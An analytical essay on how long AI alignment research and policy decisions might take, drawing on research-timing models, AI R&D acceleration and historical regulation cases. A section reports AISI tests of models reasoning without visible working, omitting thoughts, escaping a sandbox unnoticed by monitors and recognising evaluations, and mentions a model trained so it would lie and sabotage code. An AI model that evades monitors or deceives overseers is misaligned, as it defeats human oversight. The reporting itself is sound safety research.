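Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a simple example in *a note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. Twenty people would need 50 years to finish everything. Forty people, with four of them on the long pieces,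 would need 25 years, and so would four thousand. If 12 years of decisions followed, the programme would take at least 37 years and miss a thirty-year deadline whatever its budget.

Soares thinks that observing how current AI systems behave is easier to share among researchers, since many people can make observations at once. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds has to be done more in sequence. He suggests that in the worst case, the field might need a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory.

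Thermodynamics may be an example. On Opus's figures, it took 500 to 1,200 person-years over six decades, an average of only eight to 20 people at a time. Ten times as many people would probably not have finished in six years, because Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) drew on Sadi Carnot's analysis of engines and James Joule's measurements of heat. More people might still have saved some time, because few people read Carnot's work for twenty years after he published it in 1824, and that delay was due to neglect rather than serial depth.

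Soares also argues that alignment researchers do not "stack". A new researcher who is able to lead usually starts in a new direction, so four times as many researchers do not finish in a quarter of the time. This objection to hiring is weaker than it looks, because each new direction is another chance of success. Suppose each direction has a 3% chance of succeeding in any year, independently of the others. Within ten years, one direction has a 26% chance of success, while ten directions have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. More people help if the obstacle is an unlikely insight that anybody might have early, but they help much less if every direction depends on the same 25-year sequence of steps or shares the same mistaken assumption.

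Nobody has measured the serial depth of alignment (how much of the research must be done in sequence). A planner who suspects that it is large should start the theoretical work first, even with only a few people, because more funding later cannot make up for the lost time.

### How long discoveries take to reach use

Records from other fields give some idea of how long the whole process takes. In medicine, people often quote a figure of 17 years from research to practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that measured such delays and found that few were comparable. Several reported 17 years even though they measured different parts of the process. The figure is therefore a rough guide at best, and the delay should be longer when measured from the first laboratory finding than from a successful trial.

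Energy technologies tend to take longer. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross et al., 2018) found that a range of technologies took from 20 to almost 70 years to get from invention to widespread use. Solar power was among the slow ones. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but solar panels did not supply 1% of the world's electricity until about 2015.

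These delays include testing, regulation, investment and building as well as research, so a planner who treats them as research time and then adds a full decision time will count some years twice. They are better used to check the total time. The 27-year programme in the earlier examples is longer than the usual delay in medicine and near the short end of the range for energy. The records also omit discoveries that never reached use, so the typical delay looks shorter than it is.

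Software can spread much faster than medicines or power stations. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human preferences in 2017, and five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which relied on it. But that method also made the product better, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to adopt it quickly. Companies have no such reason to adopt a safety measure that slows a model down or makes it less useful, so it could take far longer to spread, even if it is just as easy to install.

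### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Comparisons help only if the planner has chosen a comparable project. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) proposed an alternative that assumes little knowledge of a problem's difficulty. It applies when a planner should give no range from X to 10X more than about a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty.

The model assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty. Researchers solve it when their total work reaches that amount, and until then they have nothing. Because they don't know the amount, they spread their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a difficulty between 10,000 and 20,000 person-years is as likely as one between 1 million and 2 million. If the difficulty lies somewhere between x and y, the chance of success by the time total work reaches z is

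ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Each doubling of the total therefore adds the same chance of success. The first million person-years buy far more than the second million.

As an illustration, suppose researchers have done 10,000 person-years of work, and the total needed is between 10,000 and 10 million, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The range covers a factor of 1,000, so ln(y/x) is 6.9 and each doubling of the work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. If total work grows by 20% a year, it doubles every 3.8 years. If yearly effort stays at its present 1,800 or so person-years, the second doubling takes twice as long as the first, and the third takes twice as long as the second.

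| Effort | Chance of success after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total work grows 20% a year | 13% | 26% | 79% |
| Yearly effort stays flat | 9% | 15% | 27% |

On these assumptions, thirty years of work would probably be enough if funding grew steadily, but probably not if it stayed flat. The two funding paths would be similar over the first five years because growth would have had little time to build up.

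The 79% figure requires thirty years of 20% growth, after which the field would employ about 430,000 people, slightly more than the roughly 400,000 who worked on Apollo. Over those thirty years, the field would do about 2.4 million person-years of work, roughly two-thirds of the total figure for rocketry.

The result also depends on the upper limit of the range. If the hardest plausible case were 100 million person-years instead of 10 million, the chance of success after thirty years of growth would fall from 79% to 59%. If it were 1 million, success would be certain after about 25 years, which is a sign that this limit is too low.

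Cotton-Barratt also discusses the Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail and no upper limit. If its shape is set to give the same 79% chance after thirty years, it gives 23% after five years and 41% after ten, well above the figures in the table. The estimated chances for the early years depend heavily on which curve the planner picks.

The model can also overstate the chance of success in the early years. Cotton-Barratt warns that it fails when a problem of unknown difficulty also requires a lot of routine work, and Dearnaley expects AI safety to require a long final stretch of painstaking testing after researchers broadly know what to do. If this routine work adds 20,000 person-years, then with growth of 20%, the chance of success within five years drops from 13% to zero and within ten years from 26% to 21%, while the thirty-year chance stays at 79%.

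The problem may also be impossible to solve. Cotton-Barratt advises multiplying the result by the probability that a solution exists. If that probability is 80%, the 79% becomes 63%. If thirty years of growing effort then fails, the planner's estimate of the chance that a solution exists should fall to about 45%.

After a shorter period of failure, the chance of success can rise if research effort is growing. Suppose a solution certainly exists but ten years of growing effort have not produced it. The easier possibilities have been ruled out, but the field is much larger, so the chance of success in the next ten years is 36%, compared with 26% for the first ten. With flat effort, the chance falls from 15% to 8%. A funder would be right to be disappointed after a decade of flat effort, but one who gave up on a growing programme at that point could be abandoning it just as its chances improved.

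Failure can also mean that researchers chose the wrong approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed budget of effort among ideas of unknown quality and cannot tell whether a failure comes from a bad idea or a hard problem. As an invented example, suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach has an even chance of being good. Within five years, a good approach solves an easy problem 80% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, and a bad approach never works.

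If the first approach fails, the chance that it was good falls from 50% to 33%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 60%. If a second approach also fails, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%, and the chance that the first approach was good rises to 36%, because good approaches are also more likely to fail on a hard problem. Researchers may therefore have reason to return to work they abandoned. MIRI once had hopes for mathematical approaches such as decision theory and now puts more effort into persuading people to pause AI. Its lack of success is weaker evidence against those approaches if alignment is hard for everyone.

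AI safety is also more like a collection of problems than a single one, and solving some of them would reduce the danger even if others remained. Cotton-Barratt again expects the benefits of a whole field of research to grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Under that assumption, an unfinished programme is still useful provided that the harm can be partly prevented, but it may achieve nothing against an existential risk that depends on one unsolved problem.

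### Mistakes that cannot be corrected

These calculations assume that researchers will recognise a solution when they have one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares think that with artificial superintelligence (ASI), researchers may not find out whether a solution works until it is too late. They argue this in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

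Yudkowsky and Soares argue that scientists usually reach the truth by being wrong first and then correcting their mistakes in light of evidence. By the year 500, scholars had agreed that the Sun went round the Earth, and most did not accept Copernicus's alternative until Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter. If the favourite theory of alignment is wrong, researchers could discover the mistake when an AI kills everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough to solve the problem, but that even three hundred years without retries would very likely end in a wrong answer.

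In the illustration, thirty years of growing effort gave a 79% chance of a solution. Suppose instead that 79% is the chance of producing a theory most experts accept, and that such a theory has a 30% chance of being right when someone first relies on it. The chance of success is then 24%. Unlimited time would raise it to only 30%, unless the extra years also made the theory more reliable. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares put their hopes in a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence rather than in a longer research programme.

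Their objection also weakens the comparison with steam engines and Apollo, because the person-years in both cases include a great deal of learning from failures that humanity survived. Boilers exploded often, and engineers learned from the wreckage. Three of the 33 Apollo astronauts died and one of the seven attempted landings failed, yet the programme continued.

Trials on weaker machines do not always reveal what will go wrong with stronger ones. Steam pumps had never needed brakes, and when Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769, he gave it none and is said to have driven it into a wall.

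Dearnaley accepts that there is a "vast and dangerous gap" between having a plausible method and knowing that it works on a superintelligence. But he thinks researchers can make many useful mistakes before a superintelligence exists. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic deliberately trained a model badly, and it became willing to lie and sabotage code to keep cheating at its tasks. Other researchers could test their detection methods on a model like that without risking a catastrophe, and learn from the ones that failed.

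How much researchers can learn from such tests depends on whether the flaws of a superintelligence also appear in weaker systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but does not regard the problem as solved. In his view, if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, alignment is no harder than building the steam engine. If some flaws appear only in systems too capable to contain, more years of testing weaker ones could barely change the 30%.

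## Checking progress in AI safety and how far AI can speed it up

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, run it on a huge scale, and use it to work out how to align something smarter. OpenAI said that to succeed, the team would have to convince other experts in machine learning and safety that it had solved the problem.

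The team lasted ten months. In its best-known experiment, from December 2023, a weak model (GPT-2) supervised a much stronger one (GPT-4), as people might one day have to supervise a superintelligence. On language tasks, the strong model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor but below its full ability. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team never received its 20%.

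The four years would have ended in July 2027, but most of the funded work never happened, so nobody found out whether four years was enough. The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because it was 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of today's total is less than 1% of the total three years later.

### Signs that the work is on schedule

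An obvious weakness of OpenAI's test of success is that experts can be convinced too early. Measuring how much of the work is done is no easier. Roger Dearnaley guessed that 10% to 20% was complete. If the true figure is 10% and the amount completed grows by 20% a year, a programme that is on schedule will have done 12% a year later. Nobody can tell 10% from 12% by gut feeling, so an estimate like this could miss several years of delay.

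A better check would be for a developer's researchers to write down, before training a stronger model, how often they expect it to lie, cheat or exceed its instructions in particular situations. Accurate predictions through several large jumps in ability would be good evidence that the researchers understood their methods. If each new model misbehaved in ways nobody had expected, the safety work would be behind, however well the researchers fixed each fault afterwards.

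Safety also has to improve fast enough to keep up with what people trust AI to do. If every year the chance of serious misbehaviour on each task halves but people give AI ten times as many tasks, serious incidents become five times as common each year, even though each model behaves better than the last. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a March post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Its graphs show the author's intuitions, not measurements.

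### The case that present methods may be enough

Some researchers think the work is nearly done. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he argued that "intent-alignment", getting AI to try to do what people want, is "basically happening", though he said he was increasingly, but not fully, convinced of this.

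One of Garriga-Alonso's reasons is the way developers now build AI. Earlier systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves, and it was unclear how anyone could teach them human values. Language models start by learning from a vast amount of human writing, which he thinks already gives them a good understanding of what people value.

He also thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny. In his view, no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly. This argument depends on developers having enough time between models to find out what went wrong. If progress stays smooth but doubles in speed, they have half as long to learn from each failure.

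David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, changed his estimate by a similar amount in January 2026. He cut the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He had found current models better aligned than he expected. He is also optimistic about *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

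If Dalrymple is right, further alignment research can remove at most eight percentage points of that risk. This would still be worth a lot of money, since a one in 20 chance of extinction is higher than some estimates for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined. Other experts are much less confident. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments coordinated internationally and the world invested heavily in safety. That is roughly the risk Dalrymple expects without any more progress, although the two men were estimating slightly different things.

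### The step beyond human ability

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agrees that researchers can learn a lot by trial and error, for instance with models they deliberately train to misbehave. But he told Transformer that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans, and nobody has yet seen how well today's methods work for that. Leike, who now leads another alignment team at Anthropic, thinks the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman.

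Geoffrey Irving gives the fullest account of why this matters. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, before co-founding Resolution, an alignment research non-profit. In June 2026, he told Tom Reed, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, that the leading companies all have much the same plan, which is to try to give a model a good character, get models to help supervise themselves as they become stronger, and watch closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work, but he expects a "phase shift" when models overtake the people supervising them, and all the evidence so far comes from before that shift.

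Irving has seen good behaviour fail to carry over on a smaller scale. Around 2022, he worked at DeepMind on a model called Sparrow, which had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. The team then taught it to write poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it also readily wrote horrible racist poems. Irving has been arguing about this with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, since about 2018, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought then that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew.

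Sparrow's poems did little harm, and the team could retrain the model. Irving worries that a serious enough failure in a superintelligence could be irreversible. Capabilities developers don't have this problem, because if an experiment produces a weak model, they notice and try again.

Nobody knows which view is right. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, an account of a talk Irving gave in October 2025, describes two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem, and researchers have to assume that a clever opponent will look for any gap they leave. In "Basinland", researchers need to find kinds of training that reliably settle into good behaviour. Garriga-Alonso's optimism makes sense in Basinland but would be dangerous in Adversaria. Irving thinks that how people train and deploy AI may determine which world they end up in.

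AI already outperforms most people in some subjects, so the step beyond human ability has partly begun. But AI has advanced furthest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where people can check answers they could never have found themselves. Success in supervising a superhuman AI in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that people could supervise one that gives political advice.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

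The third part of the companies' plan, watching for bad behaviour, depends on *monitorability*. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitors are often AI models themselves, and can check another model's actions, the reasoning it writes down as it works, or both.

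AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a May 2026 report that drew on 25 expert interviews and described how oversight might get worse. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI's tests of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't check work the model does without writing it down. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular thoughts when told to,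 although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an AI can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

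The 45% figure covers the runs in which Mythos 5.2 tried to escape. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but it has seen no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

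These findings make the good news about alignment harder to interpret. The journalist Mills points out in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Suppose one model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch it 90 times. If its successor also misbehaves 100 times but monitors catch it only 50 times, recorded misbehaviour falls sharply even though actual misbehaviour hasn't changed. Models that recognise tests cause a similar problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, so its good behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

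Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso formed their views about a year before these results. The results don't refute those views, since a well-aligned model needs less monitoring. But if the views are wrong, developers are now less likely to notice in time.

### Decades of mathematics in a few months

If alignment needs decades of research, AI might do that research much faster. In 2026, AI made much faster progress than people had on several famous problems in mathematics and computer science. For example, it disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

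In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. For about 25 years, computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with its size, and had based many other results on that assumption. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of its faster method without human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

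A month later, both companies released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. P vs NP, the mark above Apollo on Chris Olah's scale, remains unsolved. But AI can now evidently supply some of the new ideas such problems need, which weakens the argument that money cannot speed up theoretical work.

However, these problems had exact statements and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution, whereas alignment researchers still disagree about what their problem is.

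### How much faster AI research has become

AI research is a closer comparison, because alignment researchers use many of the same methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of how much AI research has sped up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

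The headline figure, a doubling in the rate of progress, is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. Still, even 1.4 is more than some experts had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

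Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up by much more than twofold. AI improves partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because researchers find better methods. If each supplies half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computers for their experiments, and AI doesn't make those computers faster. If labour and computers matter equally, labour has to speed up by three squared, or nine times. New ideas also get harder to find. Allowing for all this, Cotra roughly estimates that labour has sped up tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

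Self-reports like these can be too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a related figure, an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers work faster, their company will buy them more computers to test their ideas, and part of the acceleration then comes from those computers. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

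Even a smaller speed-up would change the earlier conclusions about serial depth. Cotra compares the effect to a "time warp bubble" in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. In Soares's example, some pieces of alignment research take 25 years however many people are hired. If AI made every step ten times faster, they would take two and a half years. The saving would be smaller if the steps also needed experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With ten times the labour and the same computers, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55), and the 25 years would become about seven.

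Acceleration is also hard to measure while it is happening. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treated its models as below the company's early-warning threshold for AI that can automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review came out in November, almost four months after the date of the models it discussed.

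### Why safety may gain less than capabilities

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before. OpenAI published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof written for a checker called Lean, so nobody had to trust the AI that wrote it. Capabilities researchers can often check their work in a similar way, by running a new model on problems with known answers and seeing whether its score goes up. The evidence of acceleration at Anthropic comes largely from tasks like these.

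No program can check the claim that a model will remain honest once it is smarter than the people supervising it. Nobody has an exact definition of honesty to give the program, and that situation hasn't happened yet. Some safety work is easier to check. For example, researchers can hide a flaw in a model and see whether a detection method finds it. But they have to judge whether the hidden flaw resembles the ones they are worried about.

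Other sciences are already running into this problem. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. On a 40-hour week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times, far less than Anthropic's employees report. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

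Suppose AI advances twice as fast, so that the 30-year deadline in the original example comes in 15 years. If safety research also doubles in speed, it takes seven and a half years instead of 15. But legislatures and treaties don't necessarily get any faster. If decisions still take 12 years, the programme takes 19 and a half years in total and fails the basic test by four and a half years.

Suppose instead that AI makes some of the research, such as programming and analysis, ten times faster. If those tasks would otherwise take nine of the 15 years, they would now take less than one. Testing and judgement would still take the other six years.

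| Example | Research (years) | Decisions (years) | Total (years) | Time to harm (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original programme | 15 | 12 | 27 | 30 |
| AI and safety research both twice as fast | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 | 15 |
| AI twice as fast, and nine years of research ten times faster | 6.9 | 12 | 18.9 | 15 |
| The same, with testing and judgement cut from 6 years to 2.1 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 15 |

Only the last programme meets the new deadline, with no time to spare. Safety research has to become five times faster to make up for AI becoming twice as fast, because decisions take up most of the remaining time. It would help to overlap the research with the decisions, as it did before, and to give safety researchers more computing power and earlier access to the best models.

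### Letting AI do alignment research

The Superalignment plan relied on AI to do most of the alignment research. The obvious objection is that people would want to know the AI was aligned before they trusted its work on alignment. An AI capable enough to solve alignment might also be capable enough to deceive them. If it had aims of its own, it could hide a flaw in its results or design a successor that shares those aims. AISI's findings suggest that it is getting harder to check whether an AI is aligned.

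The plan could also fail even if the AI is perfectly honest. Models make mistakes, and mistakes in deciding which questions to ask are especially hard to catch. Models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, for example, and the staff found none of them useful. Using more AI to check the work doesn't necessarily help. If three independent reviewers each catch 90% of errors, only one error in 1,000 gets past all of them, but if the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, as many as one in ten could get through.

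Resolution takes these objections seriously but still bets on automation. Its founders, who came from AISI's alignment team and the research organisation Timaeus, argue that if AI can do everything people can do, it can do alignment research too. The question is whether it can do so before it becomes dangerous. They think automated research may already be possible, because AI can now run experiments and prove new theorems. It still lacks the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems and experiments are worth the effort.

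One proposal is to combine automation with theory, which AI companies have mostly neglected because trial and error has served them well. AI can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs, so theoretical work may be unusually easy to automate. Theory also gives researchers another way to reject bad results. Suppose AI produces 1,000 research results, of which 100 are right. If experiments pass all the right results and 20% of the wrong ones, only 36% of those that pass are right. If a theoretical check then passes all the right results and 20% of the remaining wrong ones, the figure rises to 74%. This works only if the two checks fail for different reasons, because a theory based on the same mistaken assumption as the experiments would remove none of the remaining wrong results.

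One kind of theory that interests Resolution is an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that a method of training AI reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training and data. The method might be *debate*, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's tricks.

Irving illustrates the idea with Lyndon Johnson. As majority leader of the US Senate, Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he waited until enough of his opponents were out of the room. Few people could have beaten him at this, but a rival who understood the trick could have explained it to everyone else, and they could have changed the rule.

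A proof might show that two AI systems debating each other would behave safely if both argued perfectly, but ordinary training might never get them to argue that well. Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It doesn't expect to prove anything about real neural networks, which are too complicated. Even a correct proof would therefore need experiments to back it up.

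The organisation also wants to put different kinds of researcher in the same building. Its founders point out that if superintelligence is a few years away, separate groups that share their ideas only every six months will have few chances to build on one another's work. They would get six chances in three years, compared with about 150 if they talked every week. The extra chances would be a real advantage if progress depends on many steps in sequence.

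None of this guarantees that safety will catch up. Resolution says it is "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems are not scheming against anyone. It regards all its approaches as bets that could fail. Proof that a popular method cannot work would still be valuable, because it could persuade companies to abandon the method or governments to step in.

Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Irving expects superintelligence in two to three years, though he accepts that it could take 10 to 20. If his main forecast is right, Resolution would reach its planned size a year or less before superintelligence arrives. Irving told Reed that governments should act to slow AI down now, or preferably should have done so already.

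## Estimating how long political decisions take

Even if AI shortens the research, someone still has to turn the results into rules that companies follow. The earlier examples used 12 years for this step, but only as an illustration. Real decisions have taken from a few months to more than a century, and knowing why they differ helps a planner choose a better figure.

### The five stages of a decision

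A decision about a harmful technology begins with a *warning*, when somebody credible first reports the harm. The second stage is *accepted evidence*, when officials or leading scientific bodies agree that the harm is real. Governments then agree on a *law or treaty*, which becomes legally binding on its *entry into force*. The last stage is *compliance*, when the people bound by the law or treaty change what they do.

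In the basic test, decision time covers the last three stages. The wait for accepted evidence is partly research, so a planner should count it only once. The planner still has to include it, because parliaments rarely ban things that their own advisers consider harmless.

People have warned about AI for decades, but experts still disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of it. The world is still in the second stage for that risk.

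### Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

The histories in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) are useful here because the agency, an EU body, asked contributors to date the first warning about each hazard and describe the response. A second volume followed in 2013. The table splits three of these cases into stages, covering asbestos in the EU, leaded petrol in the United States, and the ozone-damaging gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in industrialised countries.

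| Stage | Asbestos | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1898 | 1925 | 1974 |
| Accepted evidence | 1965 | 1973 | 1976 |
| Law or treaty | 1999 | 1990 | 1987 |
| Entry into force | 1999 | 1990 | 1989 |
| Compliance | 2005 | 1996 | 1996 |
| Warning to compliance | 107 years | 71 years | 22 years |

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos dust in 1898. According to the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, doctors then identified three diseases caused by asbestos: asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, between 1906 and 1929; lung cancer in 1955; and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, in 1960. From 1931, Britain required factories that made asbestos goods to control the dust, but this did not protect the builders and shipyard workers who used those goods. The agency treats the full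 risk as known from 1965.

The EU banned almost all remaining uses of asbestos in 1999 and gave its members until 2005 to comply. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a ban in 1989, but a court overturned most of it two years later, and the agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024. Russia and China still mine asbestos, so there is no worldwide end date.

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines knocking. After several refinery workers died of lead poisoning, the US Surgeon General held a conference in 1925, where the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed the danger. An official committee studied the question for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further studies, which the government did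 not fund.

The EPA first limited lead in petrol on health grounds in 1973. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in a 1990 law that took full effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The US National Academy of Sciences broadly agreed two years later. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, it entered into force in 1989, and industrialised countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Political action on CFCs therefore took 13, 22 or 36 years, depending on whether we count to the signing, to compliance in the richer countries or to compliance everywhere. People who cite Montreal as an example of quick action usually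 count the 13 years to the signing, which came before the treaty required any cuts.

### Why CFCs went faster

The response to CFCs was faster than the responses to leaded petrol and asbestos mostly because the evidence was accepted sooner. Going from warning to accepted evidence took two years for CFCs, 48 for leaded petrol and 67 for asbestos. Going from accepted evidence to compliance took 20, 23 and 40 years, so on these dates American politicians were nearly as slow with CFCs as with petrol. These dates are debatable, though. Scientists did not firmly establish that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer until early 1988, and counting from then gives eight years instead of 20.

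In the two slower cases, asbestos and lead, the evidence came late because the illness was hard to detect. Asbestos workers often fell ill decades after breathing the dust, when many had left the job, and a child who loses a few IQ points to lead shows no visible sign of it. CFCs, by contrast, were in the air everywhere, and any well-equipped laboratory could measure them. The source of research funding also mattered. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, and its allies funded most American research on lead and health for about forty years, while NASA and other public bodies studied the ozone layer.

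The damage also became visible. In 1985 Joe Farman, who later wrote the agency's chapter on CFCs, and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. Satellite pictures of the hole soon appeared in newspapers, and countries signed a treaty in 1987. The negotiators did not officially rely on the hole, since its cause was still in dispute, but they worked under worldwide public attention.

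Substitutes made agreement easier. Makers of spray cans could switch to other propellants, and many Americans had stopped buying CFC sprays before the United States banned most of them in 1978. The CFCs in refrigerators were harder to replace. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for replacements in the 1970s, shelved the work around 1980 when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 when regulation seemed likely. In this case, the prospect of regulation led to the research, whereas in the simplest version of the basic test the research comes first.

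A substitute of a kind also ended the use of leaded petrol. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975 to meet new pollution limits, and lead ruins the catalyst. General Motors, which had helped found the Ethyl Corporation, now needed unleaded petrol for its own cars. Asbestos had no single turning point like this, because it was in thousands of products, from brake linings to water pipes, and each needed its own replacement.

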